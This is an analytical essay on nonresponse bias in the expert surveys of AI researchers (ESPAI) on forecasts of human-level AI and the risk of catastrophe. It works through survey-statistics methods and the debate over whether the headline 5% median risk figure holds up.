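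Of the traits looked up, only region of undergraduate study is consistently related to forecast HLMI dates. The difference between Asia and North America was significant in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, and the 2019 result was in the same direction. In 2016, the median forecast was 28 years among people who had studied in China and 76 years among those who had studied in the United States. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who had studied elsewhere. This gap is smaller than in 2016 partly because the comparison group now includes Europeans, who had expected HLMI sooner than North Americans did.

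The strength of the relationship also depends on the question. These are the 2016 forecasts for when machines could take over particular jobs, in years from the survey:

| | Studied in Asia | Studied in Europe | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
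| All jobs | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Forecasts by respondents from Asia and North America differed by 64 years for the automation of all jobs but by less than half a year for truck drivers. A shortage of responders from Asia could therefore distort one forecast and barely affect another in the same survey.

In 2023, the distortion was small even for HLMI. People who had studied in Asia were 39% of the responders who gave a forecast and about 46% of everyone invited. Their forecasts were 11 years earlier than other responders', so raising their share by seven points would bring the average forward by about nine months.

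Academics were overrepresented in 2019, making up 80% of responders but about 70% of everyone contacted. If they expected a wait 19% longer than others did, as estimated, this imbalance would lengthen the overall forecast by about 2%, or less than a year. That estimate is imprecise, but even at 69%, the upper end of its confidence interval, the forecast would lengthen by only about two years.

By comparison, the wording of the question had a large effect. In 2023, half of the participants gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by certain dates. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first group forecast 17 years and the second 34.

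### Which traits predict estimates of catastrophe

There is less evidence about risk, and almost all of it comes from the 2023 survey. Neither the 2016 team nor the 2019 team published respondents' probabilities of an extremely bad outcome by trait.

Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority had little effect on the answers. In 2023, 57.8% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The table shows this share for increasingly senior groups. Each group includes the ones to its right, so everyone with 10,000 citations is also in the group with 1,000.

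| Measure of seniority | Least demanding | Middle | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations: at least 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 | 62.3% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Started doctorate by 2018 / 2013 / 2003 | 58.8% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| Years in current field: at least 5 / 10 / 20 | 54.4% | 51.4% | 48.0% |

The conclusion is fair for citations. People with at least 1,000 citations were about one percentage point more likely than all participants to give 5% or more. The paper does not give the group sizes, but if the citation counts cover only the 369 responders the team looked up, the group with at least 1,000 citations would have had around 65 people, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

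Time in the field is more clearly related to the answers. The share of participants who gave 5% or more falls with each step up in experience, and because the groups overlap, the difference between newcomers and veterans is larger than it appears in the table. The median participant had worked in their area for five years. If half of the participants were in the group with at least five years, then about 61% of the newer half gave 5% or more, compared with 54.4% of the others. Among people with at least 20 years in their field, fewer than half did, so that group's median estimate was below the 5% that AI Impacts reports for the whole survey.

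The doctorate dates show a much weaker trend, possibly because the two measures classify different people as senior. For example, a physicist who finished a doctorate in 2005 and moved into machine learning in 2018 is senior by doctorate date but a relative newcomer by the other measure.

For employer and region, Grace and colleagues published medians instead of shares. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia, and also 5% among people who had studied in Asia, in North America and elsewhere. On the separate questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the medians for industry and academia were again 5%, but people who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe.

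Identical medians are weak evidence that groups agree, because many people answer such questions with round numbers. A group's median is 5% whenever more than half of its members answer 5% or higher and fewer than half answer above 5%. If 20% of one group and 45% of another answered 10% or higher, both medians could still be 5%.

The medians do support the narrower conclusion that no reweighting by employer or region could push the survey's median below 5%, because at least half of the people in each of those groups gave 5% or more. Among people with 20 years in the field, 48% gave at least 5%, compared with about 58% of everyone else. The 20-year group would have to make up about four-fifths of all researchers before the median fell below 5%.

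AI Impacts uses the medians to answer the suspicion that people who recognised its name and shared its concerns drove the results. It argues that people who studied in the United States probably recognise the name more often than those who studied in Europe or Asia, and people in industry more often than those in academia. The groups less likely to recognise the name also gave medians of at least 5%. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on a guess about who knows AI Impacts.

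For gender, Grace and colleagues report only that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They give no figures.

### How far an imbalance can move a result

When a trait divides people into two groups, the error it causes in a survey's result is simple to calculate:

error = (group's share of responders − group's share of everyone invited) × (group's average answer − everyone else's average answer)

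Women were about 10% of the people invited in 2023, but they responded at 66% of the overall rate, so they made up about 6.6% of responders. Suppose that 40% of men and 30% of women give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share would be 0.90 × 40 + 0.10 × 30 = 39.0% among everyone invited and 0.934 × 40 + 0.066 × 30 = 39.3% among responders. The survey would overstate the share by about 0.3 percentage points, even though women responded a third less often than average and differed from men by ten points.

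The error would reach one point only if women and men differed by 29 points. Even if no woman had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 55.7% of everyone invited would still have done so, which would keep the median at 5% or higher.

The shortage of women more seriously limits what the survey can show about women. About 180 of the 2,778 responders would have been women, and about 45 of them would have answered a question shown to a quarter of the participants. The margin of error for their answers would then be about 14 points either way, so the survey could easily miss a ten-point difference between women and men.

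The same formula gives a rough estimate of the error from each trait in the 2023 survey, for a question asking whether the risk of catastrophe is above some threshold. The group sizes for industry, citations and time in the field are assumptions.

| Group | Share of invited | Share of responders | Difference in answers | Error in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 6.6% | 10 points lower (assumed) | 0.3 points too high |
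| At least 1,000 citations | 25% | 17% | 1.4 points higher | 0.1 points too low |
| At least five years in the field | 65% | 50% | 7 points lower | 1.0 point too high |
| Studied in Asia | 46% | 39% | 10 points higher (assumed) | 0.7 points too low |
| Work in industry | 30% | 18% | 10 points either way (assumed) | 1.2 points either way |

Some of these errors cancel out. AI Impacts notes that correcting for the shortage of people who studied in Asia would make the results more worrying, contrary to what critics of the survey usually suspect. Even if all five errors went in the same direction and none of the groups overlapped, they would add up to only 3.3 points. By comparison, changing the wording of the question raised the share of people who gave at least a 10% chance from 38% to 51%.

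Publication venue made little difference to HLMI forecasts in 2023. Authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave a date only a quarter of a year from the one given by authors from the four newly added venues. The NeurIPS and ICML group made up 58% of the people who opened the survey and, by a rough estimate, 46% of those invited. Multiplying this 12-point imbalance by a quarter of a year gives a shift in the forecast of about 11 days. For the automation of all jobs, the two groups were about six years apart, but the shift would still be less than a year.

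The calculation also shows that when responders and nonresponders match on a trait, the match rules out only the error that a mismatch on that trait could have caused. If the 2023 survey had attracted exactly the right proportion of highly cited researchers, its result would have been about 0.1 points more accurate. Even if a quarter of the people invited had at least 1,000 citations and none of them had responded, a 1.4-point difference between their answers and everyone else's would have caused an error of less than 0.4 points.

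The same goes for HLMI dates in 2016. Citations and career length had little detectable connection to the forecasts. Region was the only measured trait with a strong connection, so comparing responders with nonresponders was most informative for region.

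## What a match on citations and careers can say about attitudes

Nobody can look up how worried a researcher is about AI. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, a survey will overstate how common worry is, and comparing the citations or careers of responders and nonresponders may not reveal this bias. The comparison is more likely to reveal it if those traits are closely related to worry.

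### Bias as a covariance

Groves and Couper's formula gives the size of nonresponse bias but not its cause. Another version assumes that each invited person has some chance of responding, which differs from person to person. Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, a paper from the Dutch statistics office, shows that the bias is then approximately

bias ≈ covariance between chance of responding and answer ÷ average chance of responding

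The covariance measures whether people's chances of responding and their answers rise and fall together. It is the average, over everyone invited, of the product of two differences: the person's chance of responding minus the average chance, and the person's answer minus the average answer. It is positive if people with higher answers tend to be more likely to respond.

Suppose a survey invites 20,000 researchers, 20% of whom are concerned about AI risk. Of the 4,000 concerned researchers, 25% respond, perhaps because the subject interests them, while 12.5% of the other 16,000 do. The survey receives 1,000 responses from the first group and 2,000 from the second, a response rate of 15%, as in the 2023 ESPAI. A third of the responders are concerned, so the survey overstates the true share by 13.3 percentage points.

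The formula gives the same result. For a yes-or-no answer, the covariance is the share of people who would say yes, times the share who would say no, times the difference in their response rates. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.02, and dividing by the overall response rate of 0.15 gives 0.133.

Bethlehem also writes the covariance as the product of the correlation between responding and answering, the spread in people's chances of responding, and the spread in their answers. The bias disappears if the correlation is zero or if everyone is equally likely to respond. He adds that lower response rates lead to larger biases, but this assumes the spread in people's chances stays the same. If everyone in the example became half as likely to respond, the covariance would halve along with the average response rate, and a third of the responders would still be concerned. This may be one reason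 response rates predicted bias so poorly in the 59 studies compiled in Groves and Peytcheva's *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (2008).

The response rate limits how large the bias can be. By Bethlehem's formula, the maximum is 0.8 standard deviations of the answer at a response rate of 60%, and 2.4 at 15%. The error in the example, a third of a standard deviation, is far below both limits.

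For yes-or-no questions, the ratio of the two groups' response rates determines the error:

odds among responders = odds among everyone invited × (response rate of people who would say yes ÷ response rate of the others)

In the example, the odds of being concerned are 1 to 4 among everyone invited and 1 to 2 among responders. In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of responders gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, on the wording that produced the lowest figure. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as others, the share among everyone invited was 23%. If they were a quarter less likely to respond, it was 45%.

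The error also differs between questions in the same survey. Suppose the survey in the example also asks a seemingly unrelated question that divides researchers evenly, and the answer has a correlation of 0.3 with concern. If only concern affects who responds, the result for that question will be off by five points instead of 13.

Attitudes can affect responses in this way even when the invitation hides the survey's topic. *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that the sponsor was a university and others that it was the March of Dimes, a US charity. Support for the charity raised participation equally in both groups. Results on questions linked to that support were biased in both groups, but less so when the university was named. The vague ESPAI invitations may also have reduced bias without removing it.

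Such a bias can also distort a trend. Abraham, Helms and Presser argue in *How Social Processes Distort Measurement* that volunteers became increasingly overrepresented in US surveys as response rates fell. This would explain why estimates of volunteering did not decline when other measures of community life did.

### Missing at random

Statisticians classify nonresponse by what it depends on, using terms that go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Answers are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of responding. They are missing at random if, among people with the same measured traits, those who would say yes and those who would say no are equally likely to respond. They are missing not at random if the two groups' chances of responding still differ after accounting for those traits.

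The name "missing at random" is misleading, because response can be far from random. If women respond to a survey half as often as men, their answers are still missing at random as long as response is unrelated to opinion within each gender, and weighting by gender then removes the bias. In the example with concerned researchers, the answers are missing not at random unless the team has measured something that fully accounts for the link between concern and response.

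A related classification, by Groves and colleagues, concerns causes. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025), which analyses a survey of US government staff, uses three of their models:

- In the separate causes model, unrelated things determine the answer and the decision to respond, so there is no bias.
- In the common causes model, something such as career stage affects both. Weighting can fix this if the team has measured the common cause.
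- In the survey variable cause model, the answer itself affects whether a person responds, as when dissatisfied employees ignore a survey about satisfaction. Weighting may then fail.

The example follows the survey variable cause model, in which the attitude being measured, here concern, affects whether people respond. Even complete data on citations could not reveal this effect if citations were unrelated to concern. The table compares the example with a field in which concern has no effect on response.

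| | Concern has no effect on response | Concerned people respond twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned among the 20,000 invited | 6,667 (33.3%) | 4,000 (20%) |
| Response rate (concerned / others) | 15% / 15% | 25% / 12.5% |
| Responders | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Concerned among responders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Concerned among nonresponders | 5,667 (33.3%) | 3,000 (17.6%) |

The survey team knows only the third and fourth rows, which are identical in both columns. In both cases, responders and nonresponders do not differ in citations beyond chance. But the survey is exactly right in one case and 13 points off in the other.

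Comparing the traits of responders and nonresponders can test whether answers are missing completely at random, and the 2016, 2019 and 2023 comparisons show that they are not. These comparisons cannot test whether answers are missing at random, because that depends on the opinions of people who did not respond.

### A weak link between citations and concern

If citations are related to concern, selection on concern should also produce some difference in citations between responders and nonresponders. Suppose the correlation between citations and concern is 0.1 and, among equally concerned researchers, the highly cited respond as often as anyone else.

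When 20% of researchers are concerned, a correlation of 0.1 between concern and citations means that concerned researchers average a quarter of a standard deviation more citations than the others (0.1 divided by 0.4, the standard deviation of concern). Responders are concerned 15.7 points more often than nonresponders, or 0.39 standard deviations. The gap in citations between the two groups is much smaller, at 0.157 × 0.25 = 0.039 standard deviations. If citations were as spread out as in the 2016 survey, the typical responder would have about 9% more citations than the typical nonresponder.

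A study would need about 10,200 people in each group to detect this gap 80% of the time. The example has 3,000 responders, so a team that looked up all 20,000 people would have only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. The table gives the equivalent figures for other correlations between concern and a looked-up trait.

| Correlation with concern | Gap in the trait (standard deviations) | People needed per group | Chance that 400 against 400 finds a significant gap |
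|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | about 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 10,200 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 1,130 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 410 | 79% |
| 1 (concern itself) | 0.392 | 100 | over 99% |

A significance test at the usual level finds a gap 5% of the time when there isn't one, so the first two rows are barely better than no information. The true correlation between citations and concern may well be below 0.1. In the 2023 result, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about one percentage point more likely than others to give at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implies a correlation of around 0.01, though this estimate is imprecise. If concern could be looked up, as in the last row, a sample of 100 responders and 100 nonresponders would be enough to detect the gap.

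The citation gaps that survey teams found are too large for concern to explain. In 2016, responders' citations, on the logarithmic scale, were 0.22 standard deviations lower than nonresponders'. Even if the correlation between citations and concern were −0.1, responders would have to be 2.2 standard deviations more concerned than nonresponders to produce this gap. With 20% of researchers concerned and a 15% response rate, that would mean 95% of responders and 7% of nonresponders were concerned. Something else, such as how much email eminent researchers receive, must cause most of the citation gap, and its effect would hide any small gap caused by concern.

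A gap between responders and nonresponders would also be hard to interpret. *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis In Educational Assessment Surveys* (2021) uses a method that combines measured traits into a single prediction of the survey answer, called a proxy. The estimated bias depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with the answer, how much the proxy differs between responders and everyone invited, and what is assumed to drive response.

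In the example, citations can serve as the proxy. Responders average 0.033 standard deviations more citations than everyone invited. If response depends only on citations, multiplying this figure by the 0.1 correlation between citations and concern gives the gap in concern, which corresponds to an error of 0.13 percentage points. If response depends only on concern, dividing by 0.1 gives the gap, which corresponds to the true error of 13.3 points. The two estimates use the same data but differ by a factor of 100.

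Sampling error makes the larger estimate too imprecise to use. With 400 people in each group, the citation gap between responders and everyone invited has a standard error of about 0.06 standard deviations. Dividing by 0.1 turns this into a standard error of 24 percentage points in the estimated share of concerned researchers.

### What balance does establish

If responders and nonresponders match on a trait, differences in that trait can't have biased the results. For example, if the two groups are at similar career stages, a critic can't attribute an alarming result to doctoral students having more time for surveys and less experience. This holds however seniority relates to concern. Similarly, a match on country and employer can answer the suspicion that the responders are a clique. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that their responders came from 43 countries, compared with 52 for everyone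 they looked up.

Comparing responders and nonresponders on citations and careers requires no assumption about hidden attitudes, but it only covers the traits compared. A match on each trait separately doesn't guarantee a match on combinations of traits. The two groups could have the same share of women and the same share of industry staff even if hardly any women in industry responded.

Looking people up can also expose errors in the invitation list, like the mistaken invitations in the 2024 ESPAI. If 60 of 400 sampled nonresponders in the example had never worked in AI, about 2,550 of the 17,000 nonresponders should not have received an invitation. A comparison by employer could also reveal that a large company's spam filter had blocked the emails, because almost none of its staff would have responded. The team could then invite those people again.

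### From measured traits to unmeasured ones

Survey teams that find responders and nonresponders similar in citations, seniority, gender, region and employer usually want to conclude that the two groups are probably similar in unmeasured traits too. They argue that strongly selective nonresponse should leave some trace in the measured traits. This is reasonable if the measured traits are a fair sample of all the traits that matter.

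The table of sample sizes can be used to calculate how much a match should reassure a reader. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that there is no selection on concern and that concerned people respond twice as often as others, as in the example. A team then compares 400 responders with 400 nonresponders on a trait that correlates 0.1 with concern and finds no significant difference. This would happen 95% of the time without selection and 91% of the time with it, so the reader's probability of selection should fall from 50% to 49%. If the trait correlated 0.5 with concern, the same result should lower it to 18%.

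Traits that each correlate weakly with concern can be more informative together than alone. Ten traits that were unrelated to one another and each had a correlation of 0.1 with concern would be about as informative as one trait with a correlation of 0.32. But citations, h-index, career stage and academic employment overlap heavily, so comparing all four adds much less than comparing four unrelated traits would.

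Economists have formalised the inference from measured traits to unmeasured ones. *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables* (Altonji, Elder and Taber, 2005) studies whether Catholic high schools in the United States improve students' results. Families who choose these schools differ from others in both recorded and unrecorded traits. Altonji and colleagues assume that the recorded traits are a random subset of the many factors that influence both school choice and results. Under that assumption, school choice is as strongly related to the recorded traits as to the unrecorded ones, relative to how much each group affects results.

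Altonji and colleagues also calculated how strong selection on unrecorded traits would have to be, relative to selection on recorded ones, to explain the whole apparent benefit of Catholic schools. On this basis, they concluded that the schools substantially raise the chance of graduating, but found little evidence of an effect on test scores.

In a survey, responding takes the place of attending a Catholic school, and the person's opinion takes the place of the results. The analogy is imperfect because economists know the results of students in both kinds of school, while a survey team knows only the responders' opinions. The assumption can still be applied to the part of the bias that runs through measured traits:

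total bias = bias through measured traits ÷ share of the variation in answers that measured traits explain

In the example, citations explain 1% of the variation in concern (the square of 0.1) and account for 0.133 points of the error. Dividing 0.133 by 0.01 gives 13.3 points, the true error. The assumption holds exactly here because citations and all the unmeasured causes of concern affect response in the same way, by changing how concerned people are.

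The formal argument is therefore much less reassuring than the informal one. Citations explain hardly any of the differences in opinion, so the total bias could be large even if the bias from citations is tiny. A small bias from the measured traits would imply a small total bias only if those traits explained much of the variation in answers.

Oster (2016) shows in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* that an estimated effect can be false even if it barely changes when researchers add measured traits to a regression. Economists often conclude from such stability that unmeasured traits matter little. In Oster's illustration, education has no effect on wages, but people with more ability have both more education and higher wages. Ability has two components, one of which varies much more than the other. If the researcher measures only the component that varies little, the false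 effect of education hardly changes, because that component explains little of the difference in wages.

Oster examined 76 results from 27 well-cited economics papers that relied on this kind of stability. Only two of the papers mentioned how much of the outcome their measured traits explained. By the standard of Altonji and colleagues, about a third of the results were robust. The regressions in these papers explained an average of 40% of the variation in outcomes, while citations and career stage explain almost none of it in researchers' answers on AI.

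The answer also depends on how much of the variation traits could explain. Some of it is noise, such as a participant choosing 5% instead of 10% on a whim, and noise should not affect who responds. Oster suggests assuming that a complete set of traits would explain 1.3 times as much as the measured ones, a figure she derived from randomised experiments. Suppose that the looked-up traits in an AI survey together explain 2% of the variation in answers and cause half a point of bias. The total bias would be 0.65 points under her assumption, and 25 points if all the variation could affect response.

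The 1.3 figure seems too generous for opinions about AI risk. It implies that more than 97% of the differences between researchers' answers are unrelated to whether they respond. Many of those differences are presumably real disagreements, which could easily affect someone's willingness to take a survey on the subject.

Some evidence suggests that Oster's method works in economics. She built a dataset on education and wages in which she knew the true effect, then hid some relevant traits. Her method's range included the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for the ordinary confidence interval. But she chose the hidden traits at random from a set of relevant ones, so the test largely met the random-subset assumption by design.

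Survey teams compare responders and nonresponders on traits they can find on web pages, which are mostly facts about careers. It is uncertain whether these traits understate or overstate the selection on unmeasured ones, such as attitudes. Concern about AI is closer to the subject of the survey than a citation count is, so it could have a stronger effect on response. But citations and seniority may reflect how busy people are, and busyness could matter much more than opinion when an unexpected email arrives. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the measured traits accounted for about 7% of the variation in who responded, which is consistent with either possibility.

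*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025), which reviews eleven ways to compare the two kinds of selection, explains that Oster's original result also requires measured and unmeasured traits to be uncorrelated. That condition is unlikely to hold for researchers, whose citations are related to their workload, field and professional networks. Redefining the comparison can relax the condition, but it produces a different ratio, and a plausible value for one ratio may not be plausible for the other.

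Even the direction of the bias can be difficult to infer. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) re-examines a study of factories by the economist Gregg, who had used Oster's method to conclude that the original estimates were too high, but that conclusion did not hold once the analysis allowed for the method's sensitivity to its assumptions. A survey team that finds slightly fewer highly cited researchers among its responders has even less basis for guessing whether its results overstate or understate concern.

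### Imbalance without bias

As the example of university and company researchers showed, an imbalance in a trait causes no bias if the trait is unrelated to the answers. Responders can therefore differ from nonresponders on a trait even when the survey's results are accurate. Suppose again that 20% of the 20,000 researchers are concerned, but that concern has no effect on response and is unrelated to citations. A quarter of the researchers have at least 1,000 citations, and they respond at 9%, compared with 17% for the others. The overall response rate is again 15%.

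| | Concern drives response | Citations drive response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 citations: responders / nonresponders | 25% / 25% | 15% / 27% |
| Likely result of comparing 400 with 400 | No significant difference | Highly significant difference |
| Concerned: true share / share among responders | 20% / 33.3% | 20% / 20% |

The survey whose responders match its nonresponders on citations is wrong by 13 points, while the one where they differ is exactly right. Real surveys probably fall between these extremes.

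Correcting a real imbalance can make a result less accurate. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* includes a hypothetical example in which weighting increases the bias because people's answers affect whether they respond. Weighting by seniority could do the same in a survey of AI researchers if senior researchers are more often concerned than junior ones but respond half as often, and concerned researchers at either level respond twice as often as unconcerned ones.

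| | Invited | Concerned | Response rate (concerned / others) | Responders | Concerned among responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 10,000 | 10% | 30% / 15% | 1,650 | 18.2% |
| Senior | 10,000 | 30% | 15% / 7.5% | 975 | 46.2% |
| All | 20,000 | 20% | | 2,625 | 28.6% |

The shortage of senior researchers lowers the survey's figure, but the extra responses from concerned people raise it by more, so the result is 8.6 points too high. If the team corrects for the shortage by weighting junior and senior researchers equally, to match their equal shares of the invitation list, the figure rises to 32.2%, which is 12.2 points too high.

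The same could happen if AI Impacts corrected its risk results for having too few respondents who studied in Asia. The correction would fix the regional imbalance, but if concerned researchers were also more likely to respond, it would move the published figure further from the truth.

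## Evidence closer to attitudes than a CV

You can learn almost nothing about how worried a researcher is from their citation count. The 2023 survey also collected data more closely related to opinions: how much responders had already thought about advanced AI, how many gave up partway, and how many opened the questionnaire but answered nothing. Critics and defenders of the survey disagree about how reassuring these data are.

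### The dispute over who opened the survey

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about AI risk, a commenter named lilly doubted that the results represented the field. Many AI researchers are unconcerned about AI risk, lilly argued, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered it differently. In lilly's view, responders were also probably younger, lower paid, more often academics and more likely to know the earlier AI Impacts surveys. The 15% response rate seemed low to lilly for a survey that paid people $50, given that the team's own benchmark was a median of 26% and medical journals such as JAMA ask for more than 60%.

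The guess about careers was largely right, since industry staff and highly cited researchers did respond less often, but those imbalances barely change the results. The objection is stronger for interest in the subject. A researcher who considers human-level machines idle speculation might delete an email about "the future of AI progress" without knowing that the survey mentions extinction, and would probably have given extinction a low probability. The emails also linked to past surveys, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients were increasingly likely to know the survey already.

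Katja Grace replied in the thread that the emails had not described the topic very specifically, and that when she tried paying $100 the year before, the response rate had if anything fallen. She asked why lilly's impression of the field was a less biased source than the survey. Lilly's evidence was conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom thought an AI Impacts survey did not match their colleagues' opinions. Another commenter had the opposite impression. Friends and colleagues are a selected group too, so neither impression is strong evidence about the field.

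The second commenter also argued that if about 40% of responders give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar, the true share would be about 20% only if people with that view were three times as likely to respond. The commenter found even a twofold effect surprising for such an indirect link, because many other attitudes would presumably have effects just as large, and together they can explain only a limited amount of variation in response. The commenter put the largest gaps between the measured groups at a factor of about 1.5, which would make the true share 30% or 50%, depending on the direction of the bias.

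Grace gave a fuller reply in a FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. She argues that most recipients had only a vague email to go on. AI Impacts also considers other ways they could have learned more, such as recognising the team, following the links or looking at the first questions, and argues that each is narrow. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably respond more often, and mentions that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But she thinks there are too few of them to matter.

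Grace's evidence on recognition comes from 2022, when she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about AI risk. All the combinations had response rates of 8–9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The response rate could also stay the same while the answers became more pessimistic, if a logo attracted as many worried researchers as it put off sceptical ones. Comparing people's answers under each combination of logos would be a better test.

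### How much responders had thought about the subject

Grace and colleagues asked participants how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little" to "a great deal", which the questionnaire defined as having a particular interest. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", and 7.6% did so on a similar question about when HLMI would arrive. The team concluded that people with an ideological stake in the future of AI cannot make up a large proportion of responders.

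This is good evidence against one kind of selection, in which enthusiasts flood the survey. In 2023, 57.8% of responders gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if all of the 10.3% were in that group and were removed, 53% of the remaining responders would still give at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. The share giving at least 10% could fall further, from 38% to 31%.

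Nobody knows what share of the people invited had a particular interest in the subject, so the 10.3% among respondents does not show that interested people responded at a normal rate. If the share among those invited was 3%, about half of the interested people must have responded, compared with 14% of everyone else. The survey would then have overstated the share giving at least 10% by up to five points.

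The next option down, "a lot", meant having thought enough about the subject to have one's own views. According to a table in the 2023 paper, 1,113 people chose one of the top two options and 621 chose one of the bottom two. About 2,700 people answered, so that would mean 41% had views of their own, far more than the 10.3%.

The table is unreliable, however. In it, 71% of the responders who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, but another table in the same appendix gives that group's median as 5%. The two figures cannot both be right, because if 71% answered above 10%, the median must be above 10%. Two of the table's other three percentages conflict with the published medians in the same way. Swapping the table's columns would remove two of the three conflicts, and would also mean that 23% of responders, not 41%, had thought a lot. AI Impacts has released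 the anonymised answers, so someone could check the figures.

The FAQ relies instead on answers from people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all responders. Grace argues that someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. Such people are also less likely to have known about the survey beforehand.

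This is the best evidence in the FAQ, and it deals with the larger group of people with views of their own as well as the enthusiasts. If the 5% median came only from worried people who had read and argued about AI risk, it would disappear once the analysis left them out.

The result leaves open a second kind of selection, in which unconcerned people stay away. Refusing takes much less motivation than taking part, and a person can dismiss the subject without having thought about it. Suppose that 10,000 of the people invited had given the subject little thought, and 40% of them would put extinction at 5% or more. If 20% of those 4,000 responded but only 12% of the other 6,000 did, 800 responders would give at least 5% and 720 would give less. The median among these responders would be at least 5%, although the median of all 10,000 was below 5%. Excluding responders who had thought a lot about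 the subject cannot correct for this, because the missing people had thought little about it.

On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about AI risk also gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that concern may lead people to think about the subject, rather than the reverse. Either way, if people who think about AI risk respond more often, the survey overstates the average estimate.

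The size of this error depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose that thoughtful people are 41% of responders but only 25% of those invited, so they are about twice as likely to respond as others. If 45% of them and 33% of everyone else gave at least a 10% chance, the survey would report 38%, while the figure for everyone invited would be 36%. So even fairly strong selection on interest could have a modest effect, provided the groups' answers did not differ much more than this.

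### People who started and people who only looked

About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. This all but rules out some critics' suspicion that unconcerned researchers quit in annoyance at the extinction questions. Of the 2,778 responders, 2,704 answered the question on how good or bad HLMI would be, so the missing answers could change the 38% by no more than about two points in either direction. The medians would still be 5% in a worst case Grace considers, in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the second extinction question.

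The 2022 survey lacks this protection, because only 536 of its 738 responders (73%) finished. Of the 559 who answered the question on HLMI's effects, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on what the other 179 thought, the share among all 738 could be from 36% to 61%. Some of the apparent fall from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 could therefore come from a difference in who kept answering.

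Grace also uses the completion rate as evidence about the people who never responded. She argues that if many researchers avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, others should have left on reaching those questions, since the invitation had not prepared them, but few did. This is a reasonable inference, but people who have already spent ten minutes on a survey and expect $50 for it may put up with questions that would have stopped them from starting. The completion rate also can't show how many people never clicked because they found the whole topic dull.

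Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) answered nothing. They had more information than other nonresponders, but they could look at no more than three pages before the software required an answer. Only the third page mentioned human extinction, so Grace thinks many probably left before seeing it.

Even if all 492 left because they thought the risk negligible, adding them to the people who answered would lower the share giving at least 10% only from 38% to 32%. The median would drop below 5% only if fewer than about 35 of the 492 (7%) would have given at least 5%. So selection among people who had looked at the questions is unlikely to explain the headline result.

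The great majority of nonresponders never opened the survey, so neither the completion rate nor the number of people who opened it and left without finishing can show what that majority thought.

### How secure is the 5% median?

For the 2023 median to fall below 5%, fewer than half of everyone invited would have to give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the responders, 57.8% did. With a response rate of 15%, the share among nonresponders at which the total is exactly 50% is

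(50 − 0.15 × 57.8) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 48.6%

So the median holds unless nonresponders were at least nine percentage points less likely than responders to give 5% or more. That would require people giving at least 5% to be 1.37 times as likely to respond as people giving less, for example with response rates of 17.3% and 12.7%.

A ratio of 1.37 is not large. Grace and colleagues found larger gaps for industry staff, women and highly cited researchers, though not for people who had studied in Asia. The survey's defender on the forum considered a factor of 1.5 plausible. If selection on concern were as strong as selection on seniority, and in the direction critics suspect, the median would be below 5%. The low-thought result makes it unlikely that committed worriers account for the median, but it does not show that a majority of the field would give 5% or more.

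Raising the response rate would help less than lilly's comparison with medical journals suggests. The table shows, for different response rates, how low the share giving at least 5% would have to be among nonresponders if it stayed at 57.8% among responders.

| Response rate | Median falls below 5% if the share of nonresponders giving at least 5% is under | Gap between responders and nonresponders |
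|---|---|---|
| 15% | 48.6% | 9 points |
| 30% | 46.7% | 11 points |
| 60% | 38.3% | 20 points |
| 80% | 18.8% | 39 points |

Lilly suggested writing to a random 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100, which would cost less than the roughly $138,000 paid out in 2023 even if 30% responded. That would show more precisely how payment affects response, but doubling the response rate would add only about two points to the gap between respondents and nonrespondents needed to overturn the median. At a 60% response rate, the result would be much more secure.

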